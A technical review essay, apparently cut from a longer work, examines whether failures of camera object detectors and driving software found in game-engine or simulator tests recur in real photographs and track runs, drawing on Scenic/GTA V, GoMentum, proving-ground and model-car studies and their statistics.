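# Do detector failures found in game-engine images recur on real camera images?

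## What it means for a simulated failure to recur

An object detector is a neural network that draws labelled boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a confidence score. In an automated car, the detector is part of the perception module (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing*). This module uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) to identify lanes, traffic lights and obstacles. A planning module then chooses a path, and a control module steers and brakes. If the detector misses a stopped van, the planning module may choose a path through it.

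Engineers would like to find such errors before they happen on the road. Real photographs are slow and expensive to collect, someone has to label every one, and the most dangerous situations rarely appear in them. Many engineers therefore test on images from a renderer, the part of a game engine or simulator that turns a described 3D scene into an image. They can produce thousands of images overnight, and because the engine placed every car, it can generate the correct labels automatically.

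A simulated failure is a case in which the tested system fails on rendered input. An engineer who finds one needs to know whether the same detector would fail on a real photograph of such a scene, because if it would not, the weeks spent on a repair are wasted. In 2022, Tang and colleagues still described the gap between simulated and real-world testing as an emerging topic.

### Scoring a detector

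To score a detector, engineers compare its boxes with the true box around each object, the "ground truth". The usual measure of fit is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(B_{true} \cap B_{predicted})}{\text{area}(B_{true} \cup B_{predicted})}$$

Suppose the true box around a car is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 25 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,750 pixels and together cover 6,250, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 0.6. If the box is 40 pixels too far to the right, the IoU drops to 0.43. In *Scenic*, a study of car detection in game images, Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2018) followed the common practice of accepting a predicted box as a detection when the IoU exceeds 0.5. Under that rule, only the first box counts.

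A detector can make three kinds of error. It can miss an object (a false negative), draw a box where there is no object (a false positive), or draw a box that fits an object too loosely to pass the threshold, which counts as both a false positive and a false negative. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. In an image with one car, a detector that draws one good box and two false ones has a precision of 33.3% and a recall of 100%.

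Whether a failure counts as recurring depends on the IoU threshold and the kind of error. If a box has an IoU of 0.52 in the rendered image and 0.48 in the photograph, a threshold of 0.5 counts only the second as a failure, although the detector did almost the same thing both times. If the detector misses a car in simulation but draws a false box in the real image, it has failed twice without repeating its failure. Researchers therefore have to fix the threshold and the kind of error before they report that failures recur.

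### Searching for failures in a game engine

A game engine stores the shape of each object as a mesh, along with surface textures, a map and rules for light. Given the position of every object, the camera, the time of day and the weather, it computes a colour for each pixel. A tester can therefore treat a scene as a list of settings. Fremont and colleagues worked this way with Grand Theft Auto V (GTA V), a commercial video game. The game has no language for describing scenes, so they wrote a plugin that calls its internal functions to create cars and set the camera, time and weather. They could choose among 13 car models and 14 types of weather and could change a car's colour but not its shape. *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors* (2019), a follow-up with the same game and detector, lists the ranges of its settings as any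 colour, any heading and any position on a road of the game's map.

Most combinations of such settings are nonsense, with cars parked inside one another or facing sideways on a motorway. Scenic, the language that Fremont and colleagues built to deal with this, is a probabilistic programming language whose programs each describe a distribution over scenes or scenarios. Their simplest program has three lines:

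```
import gtaLib
ego = Car
Car
```

The first line loads the definitions for GTA V, including the location of its roads. The second creates the car that carries the camera, and the third creates another car. Since the program gives no positions, Scenic places each car at a random point on a road, facing the direction of traffic. It discards any draw in which the cars overlap or the second car is out of the camera's view, so every run yields a different but sensible scene. The user can narrow the distribution by adding detail. `Car offset by (-10, 10) @ (20, 40)` puts the second car 20 to 40 metres ahead and up to 10 metres to either side, and a `require` statement discards all scenes that break a stated condition. *Scenic* (Fremont, 2020), the longer paper that followed, illustrates `require` with a number x drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Requiring x to exceed 0.5 makes it uniform between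 0.5 and 1.

Falsification is an automated search over scene or scenario settings for cases that violate a stated requirement. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) describe how their toolkit VerifAI draws settings from a Scenic program, runs the simulation, checks the requirement, and records the settings in a table of safe cases or a table of errors. VerifAI also computes a score, ρ, which is positive when the requirement holds and grows with the margin by which it holds. The search can use random sampling or an optimisation method that chooses the next scene based on earlier results. For a detector, the requirement might be that every car within 40 metres gets a box with an IoU above 0.5, and ρ could be the lowest such IoU in the image minus 0.5.

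Optimisation finds failures faster than random search, but the failures it finds are not a random sample of hard scenes. It favours any settings that lower the score, and a low score may come from a weakness of the detector or from a rendering artifact, a feature of the rendered image that has no real counterpart but changes the detector's output. A hundred failures from an optimiser may well all come from one artifact, such as an odd shadow.

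### The GTA V experiments

Fremont and colleagues presented the Scenic paper in 2019 at PLDI, a conference on programming languages. In three experiments, they tested SqueezeDet, a small and fast detector for driving, and found failures in game images. They did not ask whether those failures recur in real images.

| Experiment | Training images | Test images | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather and time of day | 4,000 from general Scenic programs with one to four cars | 200 general images, plus sets for good and bad conditions | Precision 85.7% at sunny noon, 72.8% at rainy midnight |
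| One car partly hiding another | 5,000 game screenshots, or 4,750 of them plus 250 Scenic images of overlapping cars | 200 screenshots and 200 overlap images | Precision on overlapping cars rose from 62.8% to 68.9% |
| One car detected as three | The 4,000 general images, then the same set with 400 replaced | 150 images for each of nine variations, then 400 general images | Precision on general images rose from 82.9% to 87.4% |

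All of these images came from GTA V, including the screenshots, which belong to a data set called Driving in the Matrix and were captured while the game's own software drove around. Neither the training sets nor the test sets contain real photographs. Fremont notes that SqueezeDet's input size, 1248 by 384 pixels, is also that of KITTI, a standard benchmark of recorded road scenes, so real images of the right size existed.

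The paper's only link to real images is a citation of earlier work, which showed that a network trained only on the Matrix screenshots can still detect cars well in real photographs. That finding concerns average accuracy after training and does not establish whether a particular failure on a rendered image would recur on a real one. Fremont and colleagues also state, in describing their method, that synthetic images can help test and debug a model trained only on real data, but none of the three experiments includes such a model.

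The omission is understandable, since the paper's purpose was to introduce a language, but it limits how far the results apply elsewhere. SqueezeDet was trained only on images from the game, so real photographs would have been unfamiliar to it, and it might have failed on them in scenes that it handled well in the game. Most engineers instead train a detector on real photographs and then test it on game images. For them, the appearance gap (the differences between real and rendered images in texture, lighting and camera effects) is more likely to produce failures that exist only in simulation.

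### Same scene, same type of scene, same cause

The claim that a simulated failure "happens in reality too" may mean any of three things. A case in which a detector reported three cars in an image of one car, seen from behind at a slight angle, shows how much these meanings differ.

On the strictest reading, a simulated failure recurs if the detector also fails on the identical scene in reality. Someone would have to park the same car model in the same colour at the same distance and angle, photograph it in the same light, and get three boxes again. This requires a real and a rendered image of the same scene from the same viewpoint. GTA V is poorly suited to that because its city and car models are fictional. A simulator with a copy of a real place comes closer. Fremont and colleagues built such a copy of a Californian test facility for their 2020 study, which asked whether unsafe simulated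 runs are also unsafe on the track, but they studied a whole vehicle, not its detector.

A weaker claim is that the same type of scene fails more often than others. Here, that would mean the detector produces more false boxes for close cars at a shallow angle than for other cars, in real photographs as well as in the game. Matched images, meaning real photographs of the same type of scene but not necessarily the identical one, are enough to test this. The claim can hold even if the original scene, rebuilt in reality, causes no failure, since a single failure may depend on a few pixels. This weaker claim is enough for an engineer deciding which photographs to collect next.

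The remaining claim is that the failure has the same cause in simulated and real images. Fremont and colleagues looked for a cause inside the game. They wrote nine variations of the scene that held some features fixed and let others vary. Changing the car's model and colour raised precision to 80.3%, while changing only the background left it at 50.5%. In further rounds, closeness to the camera and viewing angle also seemed to matter. They then replaced a tenth of the training set with images of close cars. Precision on the general test set rose by 4.5 points, and recall fell by about one point. A baseline that used cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the original failure lowered precision.

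This shows that closeness mattered for this detector on these renderings. In a photograph, a close car might cause false boxes for another reason, such as reflections in the rear window that the game does not draw. The same type of scene would then fail in both the game and photographs, but training on extra rendered images of close cars might fix nothing. Evidence for one of the claims is therefore not necessarily evidence for the others, and photographing similar scenes and counting failures gives little evidence about causes.

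### The two-by-two table

Each scene that someone tests both in simulation and in reality has one of four outcomes. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, use two names for the disagreements. A false alarm is a simulated failure that does not occur in reality, and it sends engineers after a fault of the simulator. False confidence is a pass in simulation where the real system fails, and it leaves a real fault undiscovered. Take 100 scenes that fail in simulation and 100 that pass, and suppose that the real tests come out like this:

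| | Fails in reality | Passes in reality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 40 (failure recurs) | 60 (false alarm) | 100 |
| Passes in simulation | 10 (false confidence) | 90 (agreed pass) | 100 |

The recurrence rate is the share of simulated failures that also fail in the real counterpart, here 40%. The other 60% were false alarms. The rate is nearly meaningless without the real failure rate of scenes that passed in simulation, which here is 10%. A scene that failed in simulation is therefore four times as likely to fail in reality as one that passed. A team that can run 100 real tests would find about 40 faults by testing scenes that failed in simulation, compared with about 10 by testing scenes that passed.

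If the second row instead showed 40 of the 100 passing scenes failing in reality, the recurrence rate would still be 40%, but the simulator would be useless for choosing real tests because the team could do as well by picking scenes at random. If 60 of the passing scenes failed, the team would find more real failures by testing the scenes that passed in simulation. A study that tests only the simulated failures in reality cannot distinguish these cases.

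For a fair comparison, the passing scenes must also come from the same Scenic program as the failures. If the failures are rainy nights and the passes are sunny noons, a difference between 40% and 10% may reflect only the weather, and rain is already known to be hard for cameras.

Small samples can also mislead, and studies tend to be small because real tests are expensive. With 100 scenes in each row, the 95% interval is roughly 31% to 50% for the 40% failure rate and 6% to 17% for the 10% rate, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With ten scenes in each row and the same proportions, four failures against one, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 15% of the time.

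Finally, rows of equal size don't show how common each outcome is. If an engineer draws 10,000 scenes from one program, 5% of them fail in simulation, and the rates above hold, then the 500 simulated failures include 200 real ones and the 9,500 simulated passes include 950. Scenes that fail in simulation are four times as likely to be real failures as scenes that pass, but about 83% of the real failures are among the scenes that passed.

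### How much evidence there is

Few studies report anything like this table. Lambertenghi and colleagues searched the literature on automated driving from 2018 onwards, screened 4,195 publications and kept 235 that measure the gap between simulation and reality or try to reduce it. Of these, 76% address mitigation, alone or alongside measurement, and 56 target camera perception. They sorted the metrics into families, four of which concern agreement between simulation and reality: sensors and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes. Only 61 studies report metrics from more than one of these four families, nine from at least three, and three from all four.

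The figure of 61 is less of a problem for detectors than it looks, because a study comparing individual detector failures on paired images would need only the family for sensors and perception. The larger problem is what those studies usually measure. Thirty of the 235 report a detection rate and 27 report average precision, a summary of accuracy over a whole set of images. Such averages determine the totals of the two-by-two table but not its individual cells. A detector can fail on 10% of the rendered images and 10% of the paired photographs without failing on both versions of any scene. Eight studies report pass/fail or disengagement rates (a disengagement is when the automated system hands back control).

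The mapping counts publications, so several papers on one platform are weighted the same as several independent ones. Three reviewers divided most of the screening instead of each checking every paper, and they measured their agreement on only ten pilot studies. They also could not tell from their data how many studies trace a visual discrepancy to a changed test verdict. The reviewers ask for new benchmarks of paired simulated and physical runs that report the full pass/fail table, with separate results for routine scenes and for scenes close to the pass/fail boundary.

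## Track tests that re-enacted simulated scenarios with a full-size car

In 2020, Fremont and colleagues took test cases from a simulator and re-enacted them on a closed track with a real car and a pedestrian dummy. They re-enacted both simulated passes and simulated failures, and their results include all four combinations of passing or failing in simulation and on the track. They tested a complete automated car that detected obstacles with lidar, which limits what the results can show about a camera-based detector.

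### From 1,294 simulations to seven test cases

GoMentum Station is a test site in Concord, California, with 19 miles of road. Fremont and colleagues built a digital copy of one part of it, a network of mostly flat streets and intersections. They drove around the area recording lidar points, camera images and positions, turned the points into a 3D mesh detailed enough to include cracks in the road, and covered the mesh with textures from tens of thousands of photographs. They then loaded the copy into the LGSVL Simulator, LG's open-source driving simulator. The simulated car and the real one both ran Apollo, Baidu's open-source self-driving software.

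In the scenario, the car turns right at an intersection and meets a pedestrian who starts to cross, stops partway and walks on. The Scenic program fixed the starting positions and the walking speed of 1 metre per second. It drew three settings at random: the delay before the pedestrian starts (7 to 15 seconds), the distance the pedestrian walks before stopping (4 to 7 metres) and the pause (1 to 3 seconds). Fremont and colleagues chose these three because the equipment on the track could reproduce them.

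The car and the pedestrian had to stay more than 2.5 metres apart throughout the run. The simulator measured this distance between their centres. The car's centre is 2.1 metres from its front bumper but only 0.95 metres from its side, so at the 2.5-metre limit a pedestrian in front of the car is 0.4 metres from the bumper, while one beside it is about 1.5 metres from the door. The score ρ was the smallest distance during the run minus 2.5 metres.

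VerifAI sampled 1,294 test cases from the Scenic program, and about 26 (2%) violated the requirement. The failures formed one main cluster of settings, plus some others with long starting delays. The track equipment could not easily reproduce the long delays, so the team left those failures out of the track tests, and nobody knows whether they would recur.

The team picked seven of the remaining test cases. F1 and F2 had failed in simulation. M1, M2 and M3 had passed, but their settings were close to those of failures, so a small timing error on the track might make them fail. S1 and S2 had passed, as had all the cases with similar settings. The team called the M cases "marginal", which refers to their closeness to failing settings, not to the car's distance from the pedestrian. In simulation, the car stayed further from the pedestrian in M3 (5.85 metres) than in S1 (5.45 metres).

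### Twenty-three runs on the track

The real car was a 2018 Lincoln MKZ with a lidar scanner, three cameras and satellite positioning accurate to about 2 centimetres. A motorised platform pulled the dummy across the road. The platform could not start by itself when the car reached a given point, so someone started a countdown when the car began to move and triggered the platform by hand when it ended. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half a day for about 25 runs.

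| Test case | Smallest distance in simulation (m) | Track runs | Smallest distance on the track, by run (m) | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 4 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 4 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 | 3 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 2 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 5 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 | 0 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 3 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 | 1 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 3 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 | 0 |
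| S2 | 5.95 | 2 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 |

In the first run of F1, the car braked, crept forward several times while the dummy paused, and hit it. Sorted into the two-by-two table, the 23 runs look like this:

| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed in simulation (F1, F2) | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Passed in simulation (M1–M3, S1, S2) | 1 | 14 | 15 |

Of the scenes that failed in simulation, 62.5% also failed on the track, compared with 6.7% of the scenes that passed in simulation. The exact binomial 95% intervals are about 24% to 92% for the first group and 0.2% to 32% for the second.

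Even these wide intervals are too narrow, because they treat the runs as independent. Fremont and colleagues describe the 62.5% as a share of unsafe simulated test cases, but it is a share of eight runs, all from two test cases with similar settings. If the 23 runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large in the same direction less than 1% of the time. Both test cases that failed in simulation had at least one unsafe run on the track, as did one of the five that passed. Counting by test case therefore gives weaker evidence, since two cases picked at random from the seven would both be among these three one time in seven.

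Ten of the 15 runs re-enacted marginal simulated passes, which the team chose because they were close to failures, so the 6.7% rate is not an estimate for all of the roughly 1,270 simulated passes. The rate might be lower for ordinary passes, but only the five runs of S1 and S2 tested them. All five were safe, which is statistically compatible with a real failure rate of up to about 52%.

Results also varied widely between runs of the same test case. In M2, the smallest distance between the car and the dummy ranged from 3.40 to 14.38 metres. The three safe runs of F1 and F2 are false alarms if counted individually, but neither test case was a false alarm as a whole, because each produced at least two unsafe runs. In 17 of the 23 runs, the car kept further from the dummy on the track than in the simulation. Some of the variation between runs came from the equipment, since pressing the trigger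 late changes the scenario. A safe run with the wrong timing therefore does not show that the simulator was wrong.

The outcomes in the table also depend on the safety requirement. In one unsafe run of F2, the car fell short of the minimum distance by only 6 centimetres. With a minimum of 2.4 metres, the recurrence rate would be 50%, and with a minimum of 2.8 metres, a second simulated pass would count as unsafe on the track. Fremont and colleagues also calculated the time to collision, which is roughly the distance divided by the speed at which it is shrinking. The lowest value in the experiment, 0.75 seconds, came from the unsafe run of M3, a simulated pass. The lowest value in the run that ended in a collision was 2.10 seconds, presumably because the car was only creeping forward. Under a requirement of at least 1.5 seconds, four of the eight runs of simulated failures and two of the other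 15 runs would have been unsafe, and the run with the collision would have counted as safe.

### Simulating the track runs again

To separate equipment errors from simulator errors, Fremont and colleagues used recordings of several track runs to extract the settings the dummy had actually followed, and simulated each run five times with those settings. They then measured the distance between the car's simulated and real paths for the four runs with accurate position logs.

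They could not simply compare positions at each second, because a car that drives the same path half a second late would seem to be metres off throughout. The Skorokhod metric allows for such shifts. Suppose there are two films of the same drive, and you may speed up or slow down one of them to match the other. You note the largest time shift you needed, in seconds, and the largest gap in position that remained, in metres. The distance is the larger of the two numbers for the best possible matching:

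$$d(x,y)=\inf_{r}\ \max\Big(\sup_t |r(t)-t|,\ \sup_t \lVert x(t)-y(r(t))\rVert\Big)$$

Here x and y are the two trajectories, and r is the function that matches each moment of one with a moment of the other. The metric measures the largest mismatch at any moment of the drive, so two trajectories have a distance of 1 if they are identical except for a 1-metre gap at a single point, or except for being 1 second apart throughout.

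Dynamic time warping also matches the points of two trajectories by stretching time, but it averages the gaps over the whole drive. A 1-metre deviation at a single point gives a value near 0, while a 1-metre deviation throughout the drive gives 1.

| Track run | Skorokhod, track to simulation | Skorokhod, between simulations | Time warping, track to simulation | Time warping, between simulations |
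|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, run 2 | 5.85 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 0.17 |
| "S3", run 3 | 5.05 | 2.83 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| F1, run 1 (collision) | 10.88 | 3.67 | 1.39 | 0.37 |
| F1, run 3 | 5.08 | 3.29 | 0.90 | 0.26 |

(The label "S3" is in the published table, although the study had no test case of that name.)

Averaged over the drive, the simulated car's deviation from the real one was equivalent to a constant offset of about 1 metre. The largest deviation was 5 to 11 metres or seconds. Part of the difference did not come from the settings. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not properly model the effect of a slight uphill slope. Apollo also would not start from the real car's position, so the team had to shift the starting position slightly.

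Identical simulations of the collision run differed by 3.67 on the Skorokhod metric, even though the simulator itself is deterministic. Fremont and colleagues attribute this to either the asynchronous connection between the simulator and Apollo or randomness within Apollo. A test case that failed once in simulation may therefore pass when simulated again. Measuring the recurrence rate fairly requires repeated runs both in simulation and on the track.

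In principle, if the Skorokhod distance between a simulated run and the real run is smaller than the safety margin in simulation, the real run is safe too. The widest margin among the seven simulated test cases was 3.45 metres, smaller than all four measured distances. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulator was good enough to produce runs of a similar kind, but not to guarantee anything about the real car.

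### Why the unsafe runs were unsafe

Fremont and colleagues replayed the track recordings in Dreamview, a tool that displays Apollo's perception, prediction and planning outputs. They traced four of the six unsafe runs to planning, where Apollo kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and passing. They traced the fifth to prediction, where Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The sixth, which ended in a collision, was a perception failure in which Apollo did not detect the pedestrian for at least one second.

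The paper presents these causes as hypotheses, and only for the track runs. It gives no indication of why F1 and F2 had failed in simulation. The two unsafe runs of F1 re-enacted the same test case and both broke the requirement, but one had a perception failure and the other a planning failure. If the simulated failure of F1 came from planning, the collision on the track matches its outcome but not its cause, and an engineer would have been wrong to use the collision to confirm a perception fault in simulation.

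The car carried three cameras, but Apollo found obstacles by running neural networks on the lidar data, so the perception failure was not a camera failure. The photographic textures of the digital copy played little part in how the software perceived the pedestrian. Fremont and colleagues list the sensor input as a possible source of error, including a less dense lidar point cloud in simulation and the rendering of images, but their experiment does not separate these from errors in timing or physics.

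The GoMentum results therefore include no comparison of individual failures of a camera-based detector. At most one of the six unsafe runs is relevant to object detection, and it is unclear whether the pedestrian also went undetected in the matching simulation.

Adding a camera-based detector to the recordings would not have been enough to show whether its failures on simulated images recur on real ones. The real and simulated cars had drifted metres apart, so images from the same second of the track test and the re-simulation would show the pedestrian from different positions. The detector might then fail on only one of the two images simply because the pedestrian was closer in one than in the other. To produce paired images from a moving car, a team would have to place the simulated car and dummy at their logged positions in every frame, rather than let the driving software steer the simulated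 car.

### Camera detectors on the proving ground

A parked car avoids most of these timing problems, and tests of perception alone do not need the car to react. Reway, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020) took this approach in *Test Method for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap of Camera-based Object Detection Algorithms*. They staged one traffic scenario on a proving ground by day, by night, in fog and in rain, and reproduced it under the same conditions in two simulation programs. They then ran a multi-class object detector already in series production on the real and simulated video and compared its performance metrics.

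This study is much closer to an engineer's question than the GoMentum experiment because it tests a camera detector that people might install in a car. Using two simulators also helps, because if the detector misses a cyclist in one and finds the same cyclist in the other, the first simulator's renderer may be the cause. However, the method measures a gap between scores, which does not show whether the detector missed the same objects in the real and simulated video.

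Individual disagreements do appear in a closely related study by three of the same researchers and a fourth. In *Validity Analysis of Simulation-based Testing concerning Free-space Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Reway, Drechsler and colleagues (2020) tested a network that marks the area of the road where the car can safely drive. The network draws the boundary of this area and labels each part of it as a vehicle, a person, a kerb or something else. It draws no boxes, so it is not strictly an object detector, but it can still miss a cyclist or report a car that does not exist.

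The tests took place in an indoor hall in Ingolstadt, Germany, with adjustable light and artificial fog. The test car stood at the start of a lane with a dummy cyclist in front of it and a soft dummy car in the opposite lane. The hall was lit to 470 lux for daytime and 13 lux for night, and the fog cut visibility to 20 metres. A simulated copy of the scene in CarMaker, a commercial driving simulator, used a virtual camera with the same field of view, position and angles as the real one. The manufacturer of the in-car computer had already trained the network, which makes the test closer to ordinary engineering practice than the GTA V experiments with SqueezeDet were.

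The researchers labelled every pixel of the video as free or occupied, partly by hand and partly by interpolating between labelled frames. They then calculated the true positive rate, which is the share of free pixels that the network marked as free, and the true negative rate, which is the share of occupied pixels that it marked as occupied. The table shows the difference between each simulated rate and the real one, as a percentage of the real one, and what the network did in the published example frames.

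| Condition | Error in true positive rate | Error in true negative rate | Real example frame | Simulated example frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 5.9% | 4.1% | Found the rider, the bicycle and the car | Missed the rider; reported a vehicle on the left kerb where there was none |
| Night | 8.6% | 3.7% | Marked a large area around the cyclist as occupied | Missed the cyclist |
| Fog | 335.0% | 0.6% | Missed the cyclist and the car | Missed both; took the lane markings for an object |

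Reway and colleagues conclude that simulation gives valid results by day and by night, but not in fog. That is a fair reading of the average rates, but the example frames suggest the opposite for individual failures. In the simulated day and night frames, the network missed a rider, detected a vehicle that did not exist and missed a cyclist, but it made none of these errors in the real frames. In fog, where the averages differed most, the main simulated failure did recur, since the network missed both road users in both the simulated and the real frames.

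The averages hide the missed cyclists because they are calculated over pixels. Every pixel outside the free road counts as occupied, including walls and background, so a cyclist makes up only a small share of the occupied pixels. If that share is 2%, missing the cyclist completely lowers the network's true negative rate by only two points. The closest agreement in the table, 0.6%, is also the least meaningful, because in fog the network marked very little of the road as free and so got nearly all the occupied pixels right in both the hall and the simulator.

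The 335% error is hard to interpret. If it is a percentage of the real rate, the simulated rate must have been more than four times as high as the real one. Yet the researchers explain the figure by saying that the network found no free road at all in some simulated frames, which would lower the simulated rate. Either the real rate was extremely low, or they divided by the simulated rate instead. They attribute the discrepancy to the simulator's fog model, which lacks the physical parameters of real fog.

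These results do not give a recurrence rate, because they cover one scene in three conditions and the researchers did not count agreements between frames. They also note that predictions for other frames may differ. The simulated scene differed from the real one in its objects and layout (a content gap). It had tall buildings in place of the hall's walls, and its cyclist and car models only resembled the real dummies. The vehicle on the left kerb could come from those replacements as easily as from the way CarMaker draws surfaces. But the example frames are among the few proving-ground results that show a camera network failing or succeeding on the same arrangement of objects in both simulation and reality.

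### Newer track platforms

Track work published in 2026 has not filled this gap. *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (2026) describes a test with three real cars at a double T-intersection, which the researchers reconstructed at the same time in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Two cars sent each other their sensor detections, and the third broadcast only its position. Messages from the real cars reached the simulator and produced a coherent map of occupied space. But the researchers calculated all perception metrics inside the simulator, with artificial noise added to the vehicle positions. They could not synchronise the real cars with the simulation frame by frame, and left the comparison with reality to later work.

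*Sim-on-Wheels* (2023) used a different approach, mixed reality, in which a real car drives on a real street and only the obstacle is simulated. It replaced a real obstacle with a virtual copy in the same position, kept the car's starting position and planned path the same, and found only small differences in the perception output and the braking.

Lambertenghi and colleagues' mapping of 235 studies gives some idea of why camera tests on real tracks are so rare. Of those studies, 76 used a full-size vehicle, but most often to study vehicle dynamics or the behaviour of the whole driving system. Of the 56 studies on camera perception, 30 report no physical equipment and only 13 used a physical camera. Official test procedures do not necessarily compare a detector's errors in simulation and on the track. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, checks its virtual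 tests against physical ones, but a carmaker can pass that check using idealised perception, in which the simulated car is given the positions of other road users.

In interviews for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, engineers said that a simulator may be adequate for testing planning or control but unsuitable for testing perception. They considered perception particularly hard to test because so many features of the environment affect it. One of them added that a neural network can behave differently once engineers have converted it and compressed it to run on a car's limited computer. If a recurrence test runs the detector on a workstation in simulation but in converted form on the track, it compares two slightly different detectors, and the conversion might be the reason the detector passes on the track.

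To estimate a recurrence rate of around 60% to within ten percentage points for a single scenario, a team needs to re-enact about 90 independent simulated failures, and as many simulated passes for comparison. At the pace of the GoMentum team, these 180 runs would take eight people about four days, provided that each new test case needs no new setup. Using a parked car with a camera and a dummy would be quicker, because nobody has to time the dummy's start. Covering a variety of scenes is harder. Testing 90 settings of one hesitating pedestrian covers only one kind of scene, whereas a search through existing data sets of photographs can cover many kinds without a track.

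## Tests with small physical vehicles and mixed reality

Small cars make physical tests much cheaper. The GoMentum team made 23 runs with a full-size car, while *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compared 321 laps of a 1:16 model car with 321 simulated laps. Unlike the GoMentum car, which had lidar, the model car drove by camera alone. It drove in closed loop, meaning that every command moved the car and so changed the next image.

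However, neither this study nor the two that followed it tested an object detector. Most of the systems they tested are networks that turn a camera image directly into a steering angle, and the one system with a separate module for finding obstacles used depth measurements. The studies therefore can't give a recurrence rate for detector failures. They measure how often a car that leaves the road in simulation also leaves it in reality, and the latest study also investigates whether the simulator's images or its physics cause the differences between the two.

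Stocco is an author of all three studies, and all three used the Donkey Car, an open-source model car, so they are not independent. Few researchers have checked whether results from such cars hold for full-size ones. Lambertenghi and colleagues found one study on that question among the 235 they mapped.

### One track, real and rendered

In *Mind the Gap!*, the car drove at up to 5 km/h around a printed track 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide, with no traffic or obstacles. Stocco and colleagues imported a high-resolution picture of the track into the game engine Unity so that its shape and colours matched. They gave the virtual camera the same field of view, height and frame rate (21 images per second) as the real one.

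They tested three lane-keeping networks, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch. Each had learned from a human driver to turn camera images into a steering value between -1 (full left) and +1 (full right). The team trained every network twice, once on 30 laps in the simulator and once on 30 laps on the real track. The network that drove the real car therefore had the same design as the one that failed in simulation, but different training data. Each network was tested on the kind of image it had learned from, which removes much of the appearance gap that engineers face when they train on photographs and test on game-engine images.

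All six networks drove 50 laps with unaltered camera images without leaving the road, so the team damaged the images to provoke failures. They applied 19 standard corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and changes in brightness, each at five strengths. In separate laps they added an adversarial pattern, a faint image computed from the network's training images to push the steering to one side. A lap counted as a failure if the car left the road, even if it recovered. In the physical tests, another neural network estimated the car's position on the road from the camera images, with an average error of 2.3 centimetres.

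For the 285 pairs of laps with corrupted images, the published counts give this table:

| | Failed on the real track | Passed on the real track | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed in simulation | 181 | 18 | 199 |
| Passed in simulation | 25 | 61 | 86 |

Stocco and colleagues do not print the table in this form, and another of their tables has 88 simulated passes instead of 86. Of the laps that failed in simulation, 91% also failed on the real track, compared with 29% of the laps that passed in simulation. A simulated pass predicted a real pass better for some networks than for others. With Epoch, one of 19 simulated passes failed on the real track, and with DAVE-2, 16 of 37 did.

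The 91% is high partly because the software added the fog or blur after the camera or renderer had produced the image, so both networks received images damaged in the same way. Strong blur, for example, can hide the lane markings in both real and simulated images. The test therefore provides little evidence about failures caused by rendering artifacts.

Some image corruptions caused different numbers of failures in simulation and on the real track, even when the damage was identical. Of the 45 laps with altered brightness, contrast or colour saturation, 27 failed in simulation and 38 on the real track. With reduced image resolution, there were 15 failures in simulation and 10 on the real track.

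Stocco and colleagues gave each lap a severity score from 0 to 15, based on whether the car left the road, whether it recovered and how early in the lap it happened. Both laps had the same score in 165 of the 285 pairs (58%), the real lap was worse in 76 and the simulated lap was worse in 44. The study is better known for the claim that nearly 60% of test results carry over, but this is not a recurrence rate for failures, because the matching pairs include some in which neither car left the road.

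The adversarial patterns had the opposite effect. Of 36 attacked laps in simulation, 32 failed, and 22 of these also failed on the real track. The other ten were false alarms, eight of them from Chauffeur, which never left the real track under attack. Stocco and colleagues conclude that simulation alone is enough for this kind of test, because no attack did more harm on the real track than in simulation. But only four attacked laps passed in simulation, which is too few to rule out that a model could pass there and fail on the real track.

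The team also looked for a way to find the 25 failures that the simulator had missed. They ran each simulated image through the network 64 times, each time with random parts of the network switched off, and measured how much the steering angle varied. The laps with above-median variation included 21 of the 25 failures. Repeating only those 42 laps on the real track would have halved the work and missed four failures.

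### Matching real and simulated images

Driving results do not show what a network did on any particular image. Haq, Shin and colleagues studied this in 2020 with steering networks trained on a public set of real road images. They paired a real sequence with one from PreScan, a commercial simulator, if the network's predicted steering angles for the two differed by less than 2.5 degrees on average. The paired images did not have to look alike. In one published pair, the real road has a double yellow line on the left, while the simulated one has a broken white line and a large shadow. This method is also circular, because it selects the pairs on which the network already behaves similarly.

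Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) replicated the study with the Donkey Car in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, but paired images by content instead. They drove 31 sequences by hand on the real track and recorded 7,906 images. They then used CycleGAN, a network that learns to convert images from one style to another without paired examples, to turn each photograph into a simulator-style image showing the same bend from the same position.

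The study used two networks, Autumn and Chauffeur, and the versions trained on real images are the closest to engineering practice. With the old pairing method, Autumn's errors on real and simulated images differed by a statistically large amount in 30 of 31 sequences, and Chauffeur's did in 13 of 31. With translated images, all the differences were small or negligible.

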